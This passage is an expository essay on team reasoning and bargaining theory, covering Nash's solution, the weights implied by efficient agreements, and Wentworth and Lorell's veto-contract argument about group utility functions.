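Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes ask what they should do as a team. Ann usually asks what she should do, given what Bob will probably do, but she could instead ask what the two of them should do. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach's definition, on which a person reasoning as a team member works out the best combination of actions for everyone in the team and then does her part in it. The best combination here is for both to go to A, so Ann goes to A without first having to predict Bob's choice.

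According to Gold and Sugden, this reasoning requires common knowledge that each member identifies with the group, that each wants to maximise the same function, and that one combination of actions maximises it. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Two people can adopt the same group utility function and still end up with an outcome that is worse by that function than another they could have reached together. Gold and Sugden show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose both players come to care only about their average payoff, which is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 otherwise.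 Both defecting is still an equilibrium, as in the lunch problem, because a player who switched to cooperating alone would lower the average from 6 to 5.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when people reason as a team. Bacharach thought it depended on whether a person happens to see the situation as a problem "for us". Suppose each player does so with probability ω, and otherwise defects. If those who see it that way cooperate, the expected average is

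8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²,

which is more than the 6 from always defecting only if ω is above ½. Sugden, in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), makes team reasoning conditional on assurance that others have endorsed it too. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that binds the countries that have signed it only once enough of them have signed.

In the experiments that Gold and Sugden cite, the overwhelming majority of people choose A in games like the lunch problem, and 40 to 50% cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. This is weak evidence for team reasoning. Someone who thinks Bob is equally likely to go to either restaurant will also choose A, and Gold and Sugden concede that most theories of imperfect rationality predict the same choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore would add that a player who cooperates must care about something besides the money,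 so the game was not a true Prisoner's Dilemma. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs describe what each player wants as an individual, and that someone reasoning as part of a team may be pursuing something else.

Team reasoning requires a utility function for the team. In the lunch example, Ann and Bob's shared payoff provides one. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetrical enough that averaging the players' utilities seems natural. When members' aims differ and their positions aren't symmetrical, they have to choose how much weight to give each member's utility.

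### The weights in an efficient agreement

An agreement between Ann and Bob is efficient if no other agreement would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. If they agree about probabilities and can use lotteries, every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, even if neither has thought about weights.

To see why, we can plot each available option as a point, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If two points are available, so is every point on the straight line between them, because Ann and Bob can mix the two options in a lottery. The available points therefore form a convex region, which has no dents or holes.

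Let s be the point for an efficient agreement. All the points that are better for both people lie above and to the right of s, and none of them is available. Two convex regions that don't overlap always have a straight line between them, and here the line passes through s. We can write it as

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c,

with the points that are better for both on the side where the sum is larger. Neither weight can be negative, since otherwise some point far enough to the right or far enough up would be on the wrong side. The available points are all on the line or on its other side, so none has a larger weighted sum than s. Mathematicians call this line a supporting hyperplane.

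Without lotteries, an efficient outcome may not maximize any weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the earlier example with the worst-off rule, the outcome that gave each member 0.3 would be efficient if the only alternatives gave 1 to one member and 0 to the other, but no weighted sum would select it. If lotteries are allowed, that outcome is no longer efficient, because both members prefer a coin toss between the alternatives.

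Because Ann and Bob agree about probabilities, the weighted sum of their utilities is a VNM utility function. Harsanyi assumed that the group already had a ranking, whereas we assumed only that two people reached an efficient agreement. The weights describe that agreement, but we haven't shown that they also describe the next one.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which efficient agreement two people should expect to reach. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. If we set each person's utility at 0 for no deal, his conditions are:

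- No available agreement is better for both.
- Changing the unit of either person's utility makes no difference.
- If the available pairs of utilities are symmetrical, both people gain the same amount.
- If some options become unavailable but the agreed one remains, they still agree on it.

The only solution that satisfies these conditions is to maximise the product u₁u₂. To prove this, Nash chose units in which the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No available point can then have a sum above 2, because moving slightly towards it from (1, 1) would increase the product. So we can draw a large symmetrical square that contains every available point and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). By the last condition, (1, 1) is still the solution when we remove the unavailable points.

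In these units, the solution also maximises the sum. In the original units, each person's weight is therefore 1 divided by their gain. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so their weights are in the ratio 5 to 12. Each object goes to the person for whom its weighted value is higher. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but Jack gets it because 12 × 1 is more than 5 × 2. Bill keeps his box, which is worth 4 to him and 1 to Jack, because 5 × 4 is more than 12 × 1.

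In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), Nash extended his theory to a more general class of games. He derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of negotiation in which each player acts alone.

### The next bargain has other weights

Suppose Ann and Bob have to split one unit of some good. Ann's utility for a share x is x, and Bob's utility for the rest is √(1 − x), which makes him risk-averse. If they don't agree, both get 0. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is largest when x = 2/3, so Bob's risk aversion leaves him with a third. At this split, giving Ann slightly more raises her utility by 1 per unit and lowers Bob's by about 0.87 per unit. For a weighted sum of their utilities to be largest at the same split, her weight must therefore be about 0.87 times his.

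Now suppose a rule limits Ann to half. The solution moves to x = ½, where her gain is 0.5 and Bob's is about 0.71. In Nash's proof, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's is now 1.41 to 1. But the limit creates a corner at the equal split, and any ratio of at least 0.71 would select it. That includes the earlier ratio of 0.87, so this case doesn't rule out a fixed group utility function.

Changing the amount to be split rules out a fixed ratio. With two units, Nash's solution gives Ann 4/3 and Bob 2/3, which requires a ratio of 0.61. A group that kept the ratio at 0.87 would still give Bob only 1/3, and Ann would get the whole extra unit. The ratio also depends on what each person gets without a deal. If there is one unit again, but Ann can now get 0.4 without Bob's consent, Nash's solution gives her 0.8 and the ratio rises to 1.12. Ann's bargaining position has improved, although neither person's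 preferences about the good have changed.

Other bargaining solutions lead to their own weights. Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both people the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. Peitler and Schlag's bargaining rule instead adds people's utilities, with each person's utility scaled from their worst available option to their best.

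| Rule | Ann's share of one unit | Ann's share if the limit is ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Equal fractions of the best possible gain | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Largest sum on the worst-to-best scale | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Peitler and Schlag point out that neither the first nor the second rule is equivalent to maximising a VNM utility function for the group. For example, both rules select only a fair coin toss for Diamond's indivisible good, and we have seen that no VNM utility function can rank the toss above every other option.

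### Agreeing before the proposals arrive

The members can avoid changing their weights by bargaining once, over one plan that covers every case that might arise. An efficient plan maximises one weighted sum of their expected utilities. Each case contributes separately to that sum, so the same weights apply in every case.

Suppose Ann and Bob are equally likely to have one or two units to split. If they wait and apply Nash's solution to whatever arrives, Ann averages 1 unit and Bob's expected utility is about 0.697. If they instead agree now that Bob gets half a unit in either case, Ann still averages 1, but Bob's expected utility rises to about 0.707. The agreement shifts risk from Bob to Ann, who minds it less, as a syndicate would.

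The gain is larger when each member has a veto. Suppose two kinds of proposal are equally likely.

| | Change for Ann | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | +3 | −1 |
| Second kind | −1 | +3 |
| Average if they accept both | +1 | +1 |

If Ann and Bob apply the unanimity ordering to each proposal when it arrives, Bob vetoes the first kind and Ann vetoes the second, so nothing changes. If they promise beforehand to accept both kinds, each gains 1 on average. If Ann could pay Bob 2 out of her 3, both would accept the first kind without a promise, so the promise matters most when members can't compensate each other.

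A single rate of exchange also prevents waste. Suppose Ann and Bob accept proposals that give Ann 1 unit of utility and take 2 from Bob, but reject equally common ones that give Ann 3 and take 1 from Bob. If they reversed both decisions, Ann would be better off by 2 and Bob by 1. Fixed weights rule out this pair of decisions, because no weights make the first kind of proposal worth accepting and the second worth rejecting.

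### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

*Why Not Subagents?* applies this idea to a committee with vetoes. John and David share a pizza, and someone occasionally offers to swap it for a different one.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. Under the contract that Wentworth and Lorell propose, each gives up his veto. John then loses 1 on the first change and gains 2 on the second, while David gains 2 and loses 1, so both gain overall if the two changes happen equally often.

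If the second change were three times as common, David would lose 3 for every 2 he gained. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign. David could give up his veto with probability 1/3, so that the two changes balance again on average. They then have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any group that prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. They argue that such a group can always improve its expected results by adopting some contract, and that a group with no such gaps in its preferences acts on a utility function. They wrote the post partly in response to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down, and they think their argument counts against it.

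Their utility function, however, is only a ranking. They construct it by putting the options in order and numbering them. The first contract gives John and David the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This order doesn't settle whether they should prefer anchovy to a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. John expects 2.5 from the toss and 1 from anchovy, while David expects 1.5 from the toss and 3 from anchovy. To rank lotteries, they need weights, which the contract doesn't provide.

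### Keeping the promise

Suppose Ann and Bob have promised to accept both kinds of proposal, but Bob would lose 1 from the first to arrive and would now rather veto it. If a broken promise ends their cooperation for good, his decision depends on how many proposals he expects later. Let δ be the chance, after each proposal, that there will be another. Bob expects δ/(1 − δ) more proposals and gains 1 from each on average, so he keeps his promise if δ is at least ½. If both know which proposal will be the last, whoever loses from it will veto it. Whoever loses from the one before then has no later gains to protect and will veto that too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. A single proposal from which Bob would lose 10 could also end the arrangement, even if δ were as high as 0.9, because he would expect to gain only 9 from later proposals.

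Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for John and David to plan ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. This makes more sense if a designer, or evolution, has shaped the preferences in advance.

An outside authority could fine Bob more than 1 for using his veto. Xu and colleagues study a more elaborate version, in which a leader adjusts the costs that members face until their selfish choices come close to what is best for the team. In one of their examples, each vehicle in a carrier's fleet accounts for its own delays but not for those it causes. The leader doesn't know the members' preferences at first and has to learn about them from their responses.

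### Reports, probabilities and weights

So far Ann and Bob have known what each proposal was worth to the other. If they have to rely on reports, Ann can block a proposal of the second kind by claiming that she would lose 4 from it instead of 1. Bob can do the same with the first kind, and then they again veto every proposal.

Talk can still convey information when interests are close enough. Farrell and Rabin describe an employee, Sally, who wants her employer to think her ability is slightly higher than it is. Exact claims are useless, because she would add a little to any figure. But she can credibly report a broad category if claiming the next one up would land her in a job she can't handle. Ann has no such reason to hold back, because she gains from blocking the proposal however much she exaggerates.

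In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), Groves used payments to make accurate reports worthwhile. In a simple scheme of this kind, an outsider pays Ann whatever Bob says he gains and charges her whatever he says he loses, and does the same for Bob using Ann's reports. Accepting a proposal of the second kind is then worth −1 + 3 = 2 to Ann. If Bob is honest, she wants the pair to accept any given proposal exactly when its true total is positive. But the outsider has to pay out 2 each time, and the scheme works only if the value Ann and Bob each place on an extra dollar stays constant.

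They also need similar expectations. Ann will sign only if she expects more than a quarter of the proposals to favour her, and the same goes for Bob. If each expects only a tenth to be favourable, each expects to lose 0.6 and neither signs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help, and here they would. If whoever gains 3 pays the other 2, both end up with 1 every time. A larger payment would turn the agreement into a bet, and the weights would generally shift with the results, as they did for the machine that divided the cake.

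Wentworth and Lorell call what remains "a bargaining problem". Nash's solution could settle it, but he assumed that the bargainers know each other's preferences. In the earlier division of one unit, Bob would do better to hide his caution. If he convinced Ann that his utility was 1 − x, they would split the unit equally, and he would get half instead of a third.

Ann and Bob can put off part of this dispute. Any ratio of weights between 1/3 and 3 leads them to accept both of the original kinds of proposal, so they can sign a contract that covers only those. If a later proposal is worth +3 to Ann and −2 to Bob, they should accept it if her weight is more than 2/3 of his and reject it if her weight is less. The contract doesn't specify whether her weight is above or below that threshold, so they have to bargain again or leave the proposal unranked.
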